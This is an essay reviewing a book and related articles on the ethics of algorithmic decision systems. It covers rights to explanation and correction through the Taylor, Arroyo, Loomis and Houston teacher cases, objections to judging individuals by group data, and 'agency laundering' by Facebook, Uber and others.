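The book turns these ideas into principles, starting from the case of Catherine Taylor of Arkansas. The Red Cross turned her down for a job after a background check by ChoicePoint confused her with a Catherine Taylor in Illinois who faced a drug charge. ChoicePoint said it could not change its data sources, so the error would recur. Taylor then found at least ten other companies with false reports about her. One had included charges against a Chantel Taylor in Florida.

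Under the Principle of Informed Practical Agency, a person has a claim to information about a decision system if four conditions hold:

- The information would help her act on her values.
- She needs that help because the system has restricted her ability to do so.
- The system weighs heavily on an important part of her life.
- The information would allow her to correct or reduce the system's effects.

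Other considerations can outweigh a person's claim to information about a decision. The claim is stronger if the system is supposed to judge her on things she is responsible for. It is also stronger if the system makes errors, even if they are too rare to make the whole system unacceptable.

Taylor needed more than information, because companies that knew of their mistakes would not fix them. The Principle of Informational Control therefore gives people a claim to correct false data. The conditions are similar: the system has restricted the person's practical agency, the effects on her life are serious, and correcting the data would undo or reduce them. This claim is also stronger if the system is supposed to reflect things she is responsible for.

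The Principle of Informed Cognitive Agency requires only that the system affect a significant part of the person's life, so it is easier to satisfy than the practical principle. Responsibility again strengthens the claim. Rubel and colleagues think the cognitive principle usually calls for less technical information. Someone who fails a background check might need to know only that an algorithm was involved, what its main limitations are, how lightly the law regulates it and which factors mattered most. They say people are owed whatever is most "morally salient", a term vague enough that a company and an applicant could easily disagree about what it covers.

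### Carmen Arroyo's apartment

In April 2016, Carmen Arroyo asked to move to a larger apartment in her building in Connecticut so that her son Mikhail could live with her. An accident the year before had left him unable to speak, walk or care for himself. The property manager, WinnResidential, screened him with CrimSAFE, a CoreLogic program that searches criminal records. The program reported finding a record, and the on-site manager told Arroyo that the application had failed.

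According to the book, CoreLogic gave the details to neither the landlord nor the applicant. The Second Circuit's federal appeals ruling in Arroyo's lawsuit, *CFHC v. CoreLogic Rental Prop. Sols* (2026), corrects this. CrimSAFE showed users the full record by default, but WinnResidential chose to hide it from on-site staff out of concern that personal interests, such as leasing commissions, would influence their decisions. Its senior managers had access to the record, which was a pending shoplifting charge in Pennsylvania.

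Arroyo's case meets all four conditions of the practical principle. The refusal kept her from caring for her son, Mikhail, at home, which was an important part of her life, and she could act on the information once she had it. WinnResidential told her about the charge in December 2016, eight months after the refusal. She contacted the Pennsylvania court, and by April 2017 the charge had been dropped. Mikhail was allowed to move in that June, ten days after a state hearing on a discrimination complaint she had filed. The complaint may have mattered more than the dropped charge, but for eight months she had not known what to contest.

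The book uses Arroyo's case mainly to illustrate cognitive agency, on the grounds that she could not act effectively. The ruling suggests that she could act as soon as someone told her what the problem was, so the practical principle explains most of the wrong done to her. The principle about correcting data fits Taylor's case but not Arroyo's, because the charge in Arroyo's case really was pending.

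It is also unclear who owed Arroyo the information. When she asked CoreLogic for the file, it first required a power of attorney, which Mikhail could no longer grant, and later a copy of her conservatorship certificate with a visible seal. The trial judge held CoreLogic liable for the months it insisted on the power of attorney. The Second Circuit reversed this because Arroyo had never sent a valid certificate. It also held that CoreLogic had not caused the refusal, since the landlord set the criteria and made the decision. The book's principles describe what a person may claim but don't specify who must provide it. In this case, WinnResidential seems to have owed her the information, since it made the decision and had access to the reason.

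For cases like this, Rubel and colleagues recommend counterfactual explanations, an idea they take from Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell. Such an explanation identifies a small change, perhaps the smallest, that would have led to a different decision. Mikhail's explanation would have been that he had one criminal charge and would have been accepted with none. An explanation like this is easy to understand and produce, and it reveals nothing about the program's code. With it, Arroyo would have learned in April what she did not learn until December.

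A counterfactual explanation would have done less for the Houston teachers. Suppose a teacher's pupils grew 5 points less than the state average, with a standard error of 2. Her quotient is −2.5, which puts her in the bottom category, and the explanation would be that one more point of growth would have moved her out of it. She would learn how close she was to the next category, but not whether the district had attributed the right pupils to her or what she should do differently in class. Rubel and colleagues acknowledge that such explanations will not always be enough.

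### Too much, too little, and who would use it

Rubel and colleagues deny that the principles entitle everyone to information about nearly every algorithm that affects them, because most systems do not restrict anyone's practical agency or affect a significant part of life. Music recommendations and suggested driving routes do neither, while insurance premiums and air fares are borderline. The practical principle also requires that the information help the person correct or reduce the effects. This reply is weaker for the cognitive principle, which has no such requirement. For that principle, they rely on the information being less burdensome to provide, which is true of a general description but not of a study of whether a tool is accurate in a particular state.

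Most people would probably never use the information, and providing it costs money. Rubel and colleagues compare this with medicine, where few patients refuse treatment but doctors must still inform all of them. They also weigh cost against a person's claim to information, so an expensive disclosure needs higher stakes or a greater practical benefit to justify it.

The principles may also cover too little. Rubel and colleagues imagine a man, DJ, whose privileged upbringing was paid for by child labour and the sale of addictive substances, and whose parents hide this from him. His cognitive agency suffers, but other members of his society also seem to have a claim to know, even if the truth barely affects their own lives. The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney found that Google searches for names associated with Black people were more likely to bring up advertisements suggesting an arrest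 record, whether or not the person had one. White people have little personal stake in this but arguably still have a claim to know.

To account for such claims, Rubel and colleagues introduce "democratic agency", which concerns the information citizens need to judge whether their institutions are legitimate. Seth Lazar makes a related argument that governing power must be open to public knowledge and challenge, according to *Legitimacy, Authority, Democracy, Explanation, in Oxford Studies in Political Philosophy*, a notice from his research group, MINT. Rubel and colleagues' reply is reasonable, but in making it they concede that practical and cognitive agency do not explain everything people are owed. It also makes the first objection harder to answer, because citizens could have an interest in many systems that never score them.

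### A change of position on Loomis

In the article, Rubel and colleagues argue that Loomis's claim based on cognitive agency plausibly extends to "both proprietary and audit information", which would include at least some of what Northpointe kept secret. In the book, they retract this. They write that Loomis should know that a proprietary algorithm was involved, how well it predicts reoffending and which factors led to his sentence, but that details of how COMPAS functions would not advance his cognitive agency. They now base his claim to technical information on practical agency, and mostly so that his lawyers can use it. They add that the court did respect his cognitive agency, because the trial judge had given his own reasons for the sentence.

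The narrower claim is more believable, since few defendants would understand their lives better if they had a table of weights. But nobody had studied how well COMPAS predicts reoffending in Wisconsin, so Loomis could not have learned this from the judge's reasons, and he still lacked some of the information on the book's own list.

The change also weakens the article's answer to its opening puzzle. If the score made no difference to the sentence, it is hard to see how COMPAS restricted Loomis's practical agency or what effect he could have corrected. The appeal to cognitive agency better explained how he was wronged, because it does not depend on the outcome, but the book now says that the court respected his cognitive agency. Loomis does seem to have needed the information to find out whether the score had made a difference, but this supports a right to investigate a possible wrong more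 than it shows that one occurred.

### Rival accounts and European law

Kate Vredenburgh (2021), in *The Right to Explanation*, bases the right on a different interest, which she calls informed self-advocacy. This is the ability to represent one's interests and values to decision-makers and to adapt one's behaviour to their rules. She argues that opaque systems threaten this ability, which matters especially in hierarchical institutions that people cannot avoid. The right covers causal and normative explanations of the rules. A Houston teacher could presumably ask how the model produced her rating and what justified using it to end contracts.

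Self-advocacy is close to practical agency. It makes it clearer than the book does that the institution with power over the person owes the explanation. But it is less useful for someone who has no further decision to influence and only wants to understand what happened to her. Cognitive agency is most useful in such cases.

Elanor Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and The Right to Explanation*, doubts that automated systems can supply the explanations people want from them, and proposes judging the systems by their outcomes. This is a serious worry about complex machine-learning models. It applies less to the Houston model and COMPAS, where the immediate obstacle to explanation was trade secrecy. Judging systems by their outcomes would also leave Loomis with no complaint if his sentence would have been the same anyway.

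Rubel and colleagues also use their principles to defend rights in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. These rights let people see the data held about them, have errors corrected and, with exceptions, refuse significant decisions based solely on automated processing. When the book appeared, scholars disagreed about whether the GDPR also contained a right to an explanation.

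The EU's highest court has since ruled that it does. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet. Her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a post on a consumer-law blog. The Court of Justice's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), reports that the person must be able to understand which of her data were used in the decision and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, but it may be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, which is effectively a counterfactual explanation.

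The explanation must enable the person affected to understand the decision and challenge it. These two aims closely match the book's two kinds of agency. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the protected information to a court or regulator, which then decides how much the person may see. In Wisconsin, by contrast, Northpointe kept the weights even from the judges.

The ruling concerns automated decisions, so it would probably not help a defendant whose judge merely consulted a score. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act is broader, because it provides for an explanation of the part a high-risk AI system played in a significant decision, including one made by a person who relied on the system's output. The Act classifies worker evaluation as a high-risk use, so teachers in a case like Houston's could eventually benefit.

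## Judging individuals by group results, and hiding who decided

Wagner and Braeuner already knew why their ratings had dropped, so an explanation would not have satisfied them. They complained that the ratings depended on how other teachers' pupils had done. Rubel and colleagues call this "herding", by which they mean merging individuals' interests or results into those of a group.

### Rawls and the separateness of persons

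The idea comes from Rawls's objection to classical utilitarianism, the view that the right policy produces the greatest total satisfaction. A person may sensibly put up with an hour at the dentist to avoid months of toothache, because the same person bears the pain and gets the benefit. Rawls thought utilitarians extend this reasoning to a whole society, as if everyone's desires belonged to one person. They will then accept a loss to one person for a larger gain to others, even if the loser gets nothing back. He argued that this ignores that people are separate.

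Rubel and colleagues make the same objection to algorithmic systems, which can improve a total or an average without tracking who gains and who loses. They mention cost-effectiveness analysis in health care, which rations scarce treatment to do the most good across a population and can be hard on particular patients.

### Uber's drivers

The paper's longest example is Uber, which settles some customer complaints partly by checking whether the driver left the route its software had suggested. But according to a 2017 article by Ryan Calo and Alex Rosenblat, on which Rubel and colleagues rely, the software chooses routes partly to help Uber learn about the area it serves, not only to suit the driver or the passenger. Some drivers therefore explore routes for the benefit of the whole system.

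Rubel and colleagues call Uber's method a "multi-arm bandit algorithm" and treat this as another name for ant colony optimisation, but the two are different. A bandit algorithm chooses repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs, and balances trying unfamiliar ones against using the best one found so far. Ant colony optimisation searches for a short path through a network by simulating many ants that leave stronger trails on better routes, which later ants are more likely to follow. The mistake does not affect the argument, which depends only on some drivers exploring so that others can profit. Unlike real ants, which share the food their scouts find, drivers benefit indirectly at best, and Calo and Rosenblat suggest that they may be training their own replacements.

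Uber also nudged drivers to work longer. The New York Times reported in 2017 that some local managers used a female persona when texting drivers because more drivers responded to it. The app used techniques from games to show drivers how well they had done and how much better they could do if they kept driving.

Rubel and colleagues concede that none of this necessarily makes Uber's conduct wrong. A company may have no duty to treat its drivers' interests as separate from its own, and Uber was not holding any individual driver responsible for what the drivers did collectively. Uber is also an awkward example because a company that pursues growth may not count a driver's losses at all, whereas a utilitarian includes them in the total.

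The concession also shows that "herding" covers two things. Uber subordinated its drivers' interests to a larger scheme, which resembles what Rawls objected to. In the court cases, officials judged one person by facts about other people. A school could do either without the other. It might assess each teacher only by her own work and still sacrifice some teachers for the general good, or it might rate her by her colleagues' results without benefiting anyone.

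### A school-wide score and an individual sentence

Wagner's case is the clearest example of judging someone by group results. Rubel and colleagues say that the evaluation confused her own performance with her school's. The confusion matters because Tennessee used the school's result to rate individual teachers. If a school instead shared a bonus among all its staff whenever its results improved, a gym teacher would receive it as a member of the school, and nobody would be making a claim about her teaching.

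Loomis argued that he had a right to an individualised sentence, and that the judge had sentenced him as a member of a high-risk group. As Rubel and colleagues read the decision, the Wisconsin Supreme Court agreed that a sentence based on a COMPAS score alone would violate this right. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge had also considered facts about Loomis himself, namely the read-in charges and his record under supervision. It required judges in future cases to weigh all relevant factors and barred them from using the scores to identify aggravating or mitigating ones.

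This doesn't fully answer Loomis's objection. The judge needs the score only if it adds something to the judge's other reasons, and in that case the sentence still depends partly on what other offenders did.

Rubel and colleagues think courts recognise the hazards of herding but are reluctant to overturn the results. In *Trout v. Knox County Board of Education*, another Tennessee case about value-added scores, a federal court held that the teachers had no property interest strong enough to trigger due process protections.

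### Whether every prediction is herding

A judge who ignored COMPAS would still have to generalise. If he took Loomis's twelve earlier arrests as a sign of danger, he would be relying on what he knew about other people with long records. Jorgensen, in *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law*, accepts that every risk score involves this kind of inference. In 1933, parole boards in Chicago had a tool that sorted prisoners into nine groups by facts such as marital status and work history, and reported how often past members of each group had been rearrested. COMPAS is more elaborate, but its scores are based on the same reasoning.

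If herding meant drawing any conclusion about a person from facts about others, a ban on it would rule out most forecasts of what people will do. Jorgensen therefore asks what else a right to "be treated as an individual" might protect. A tool with many variables can fit a sentence to a defendant more closely than broad sentencing categories do, so the right is not a right to a more personalised decision. Some philosophers defend a right to be presumed law-abiding until one's own conduct shows otherwise, but that would not help someone who, like Loomis, had already pleaded guilty.

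Jorgensen proposes that it is a right to a fair distribution of the benefits and burdens of the law. Other people's crimes do not justify imposing extra costs on someone who happens to resemble them. She concludes that officials may use a factor to predict crime only under three conditions:

- People can deliberately control it.
- Officials are open about using it, so that citizens can avoid or criticise it.
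- Any extra burdens that people cannot avoid bring greater benefits to the same people who bear them.

Under these conditions, COMPAS could not use Loomis's answers about his parents to raise his score, and its weights could not be secret. It could presumably still count his convictions, since he could have avoided them. Jorgensen thinks openness would reduce accuracy only slightly, because a crude predictor that used only date of birth and the number of prior convictions did at least as well as COMPAS. She doubts that many predictive tools for street crime could meet all three conditions, but she is more hopeful about financial crime, where offenders tend to be better off and extra scrutiny is little more than a nuisance to them.

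Her account explains Loomis's complaint better than herding does, because it does not require courts to stop generalising. It is also closer to Rawls, whose objection was about who bears burdens for whose benefit. But it relies heavily on whether people control the factors that count against them and whether the burdens are fair. *What Can Agents Reasonably Endorse?* already covers both under responsibility and relative burden, so herding adds little as a separate argument.

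Others think such conditions do not go far enough. In *Beyond “Fairness”*, Sabera builds on Jorgensen's work to argue that predictive punishment is incompatible with negative retributivism, the view that the state may never punish people more than they deserve. In *Beyond Algorithmic Equality*, Dancy (2026) warns that risk tools may treat people as predestined to commit crime because of experiences such as parental neglect or domestic violence.

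Rubel and colleagues did not give herding a chapter in their book, and the index has no entry for herding, the separateness of persons or individualised sentencing. The idea still appears in the chapter on reasonable endorsement, because the theories behind the test share it. Under these theories, an action is judged by whether it respects each person it affects, and not only by whether it increases everyone's combined welfare. Tennessee could not justify Wagner's rating to her just by showing that the system helped pupils overall. This seems a better place for the idea, since it supports the test without requiring a general objection to the use of group data.

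### The owner and the consultant

The article's last argument is about the people who use a system, not those it scores. Rubel and colleagues imagine a business owner who wants to replace her older, better-paid employees with contractors. She hires a consultant to review the business, knowing the consultant will recommend the change. When the employees complain, she cites the consultant's report.

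The owner could have dismissed them herself, and perhaps she would have been justified. But by hiring the consultant she implied that someone competent and disinterested had weighed the evidence and might have reached a different conclusion. Rubel and colleagues call this agency laundering, by comparison with money laundering, in which a criminal mixes illegal cash with legitimate income to hide where it came from. They say that someone launders her agency if four conditions hold:

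- She has both the official authority and the actual power to make a decision.
- She gives practical authority over it to some other process, person or entity.
- She credits the other's conclusions with morally relevant qualities, such as neutrality or reliability.
- She thereby obscures her own authority over the decision.

Rubel and colleagues argue that the Houston school district used a value-added model to hide its own responsibility for decisions about teachers. The district had the authority to hire and fire teachers but deferred to the model, which it repeatedly described as rigorous, complex and reliable. Even if the model measured pupils' progress well, it might not have measured teaching well. The district itself had chosen to part with most of the teachers who scored badly, and it had never audited the scores.

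Rubel, Castro and Pham add that SAS, the model's developer, put reliability ahead of simplicity, and they call this a form of obfuscation. The charge seems unfair, since a complicated model may be more accurate.

In court, the district denied that it had dismissed anyone on the scores alone. This complicates the charge of agency laundering a little, because the denial played down the model's role rather than the district's. The letters to teachers are better evidence of laundering, because in them the district gave low scores as the reason for ending a contract without mentioning that it had decided to treat low scores as a reason.

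In the Loomis case, the trial court had authority over the sentence, gave COMPAS some influence and implied that the tool was accurate and neutral. But Rubel and colleagues find no agency laundering, because the judge gave his own reasons and the Wisconsin Supreme Court made clear that the decision belongs to the judge. Rubel's former mentor wrote the opinion they praise, but readers can check their argument against the ruling.

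The limits came after the sentencing, however, so they cannot show that the trial judge was open about his role. Only his own explanation can do that, and it listed the risk tools among his reasons. In *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021) consider whether he might have come up with his other reasons to fit a conclusion that COMPAS had suggested. They reply that he would then have hidden the tool's influence, not his own. This is correct under their definition, but it reveals a gap in the protection the limits offer. A judge who follows the score can meet the requirement of independent reasons by writing some down afterwards, and the defendant still will not learn why he went to prison.

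### The fuller definition

The article's four conditions largely follow Rubel, Pham and Castro's 2019 conference paper, *Agency Laundering and Algorithmic Decision Systems*. Rubel, Castro and Pham's longer paper of the same year, *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, gives a more developed definition that replaces authority with moral responsibility. The book keeps this definition.

They explain responsibility through H. L. A. Hart's story of a ship's captain who gets drunk and wrecks his ship. The captain has a duty to keep the ship safe, his drinking helps explain the wreck, and he is morally responsible if he also had the necessary capacities, including access to the relevant facts. Being responsible means that others may ask him to account for his reasons. On the fuller definition, someone launders her agency if

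- she is morally responsible for some area of decisions;
- she ensures that something or someone else plays a part in causing what happens there;
- she credits that other party's actions with morally relevant qualities;
- she thereby obscures the extent of her own causal role;
- as a result, she fails to account adequately for events for which she is morally responsible.

Rubel and colleagues illustrate the last requirement with a university department chair who wants to abolish phlogiston studies but fears her colleagues' anger. She delegates the decision to a committee of people she knows agree with her. In a variant, she knows that any committee would vote the same way, but she sets one up because she believes the department should be governed democratically. Her role may be hard to see in both cases, but in the second she owes her colleagues only an explanation of why she formed a committee,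 and she can give it truthfully. The article's shorter definition does not clearly distinguish the two cases.

Laundering is wrong, on this view, because it prevents people from demanding reasons from the person who owes them those reasons. This can happen even if the decision was acceptable. If the judge had deliberated properly about Loomis but written only that he agreed with COMPAS, he would have laundered his agency without failing in any other duty.

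### Facebook and Uber

In 2017, ProPublica found that Facebook let advertisers target more than 2,200 users in a category called "Jew hater". Facebook's system flagged the audience as too small and suggested adding other categories, including "Second Amendment". Facebook approved the advertisement with minor changes. It later explained that algorithms had built the categories from what users entered in their profiles. Its chief operating officer, Sheryl Sandberg, said the company had never intended or anticipated this use.

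Rubel and colleagues call this a clear case of laundering. Facebook had chosen to sell targeted advertising with very little human supervision, which saved labour costs, and its explanation directed attention to the algorithms instead of that choice. They think this is laundering even if Facebook was merely negligent. The case is less clear than they suggest, because Facebook admitted the problem and promised to deal with it. They reply that the promise shows the problem was within Facebook's control. That supports holding the company responsible, but not the further charge that it failed to account for its conduct. They say Facebook owed a detailed explanation of its intentions, reasons and actions, but not how detailed it had to be.

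Uber's app might remind a driver that she was close to her goal of earning $50, or offer her the next ride before she had finished the current one. Rubel and colleagues do not count this as laundering, because Uber openly described these techniques as ways to keep people driving. But they allow that it might be laundering if the app weakened drivers' wills so much that the decision to drive was no longer their own.

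Rubel and colleagues judge Uber's predictions of surge pricing differently. Fares rise when passengers outnumber drivers, so Uber would tell drivers when it expected this to happen. But telling them made the higher fares less likely. Suppose 100 people want rides and only 60 drivers are working. If the prediction brings out 40 more, the shortage disappears, and a driver who went to Times Square on New Year's Eve for the higher fare receives the ordinary one. Travis Kalanick, then Uber's chief executive, said that the market set surge fares. Rubel and colleagues reply that Uber designed the pricing system and used it to bring drivers out, so blaming the market was not an adequate explanation.

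### Responsibility gaps and unintended laundering

Laundering requires that someone is responsible, unlike a responsibility gap, a term Andreas Matthias introduced in 2004 for cases in which nobody is. Matthias argued that when a machine learns and changes its own rules as it operates, its makers and users may have too little control to be responsible for what it does. One of his examples is a toy that injures a child while learning to move around a new home.

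Rubel and colleagues leave open whether responsibility gaps exist, but they point out that the manufacturer decided to sell the toy, perhaps without enough testing. If the company then says that nobody could have predicted what a learning machine would do, it launders its agency by claiming a responsibility gap. An organization does not launder its agency when it openly adopts a risk tool to reduce arbitrary judgements and admits the tool's biases, because everyone can see the decision it has to defend.

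Laundering can also involve shifting blame onto a person rather than an algorithm. Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when the larger system around her fails. Rubel and colleagues give the example of an automated car whose human supervisor has too little time to react before an accident. The company could use her presence to hide its own part in the accident.

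Johnston (2023), in *The Algorithm Decides*, published in an undergraduate philosophy journal, argues that laundering can be unintentional, although the examples of the owner and the consultant suggest a deliberate trick. Organisations often describe an opaque system as if it were a person to help people understand results that affect them. This may be well meant, but it attributes the decision to something that cannot answer for it and makes it harder for people to seek a remedy. A landlord who tells an applicant that "the system declined you" may think he is being helpful. It would help her more to learn that he refuses anyone with a pending criminal charge, because then she would know whose rule to challenge.

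Rubel and colleagues write that inadvertent laundering appears compatible with their definition, though they leave its moral importance for later work. They seem to be right, since none of the definition's five conditions refers to intention. They can also contrast the two department chairs without appealing to motives, because the first chair owes her colleagues an account of her plan to abolish the subject whether or not she meant to hide it. They do say that she set up a sham to avoid giving that account, which suggests that laundering must be intentional. But it is more plausible that laundering can be unintentional, and that it is then closer to carelessness than to deceit, and less blameworthy.

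A related worry concerns AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. In *Agents Without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle (2025) argue that companies may have an incentive to persuade the public that their models are "agentic", because this can shift blame from the companies to the models.

### Committees and algorithms

None of the four arguments applies only to computers, as Rubel and colleagues admit. A committee or bureaucracy can also use procedures that people could not reasonably endorse, keep its reasons secret, ignore differences between individuals and hide who made a decision. Ferreira, in *Inscrutable processes*, likewise notes that guidance that doesn't come from an algorithm can be inscrutable, and adds that inscrutable guidance is not automatically inappropriate.

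Rubel and colleagues give three reasons why algorithms can make the problems worse. First, people trust mathematical models too much. Second, people are reluctant to criticise systems they believe are hard to understand, whereas they have some intuitive sense of how committees go wrong, for instance through groupthink. Third, algorithmic systems are often proprietary, so intellectual property law protects them from scrutiny in a way it does not protect committees.

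The first two reasons depend on how people react, which can change as they get used to these systems. An algorithm can also be easier to examine than a committee, since an auditor with access can change one input and rerun the algorithm. In Houston and Wisconsin, the main obstacle was secrecy, and public bodies can avoid much of it by buying only systems that both they and the people being scored can check.
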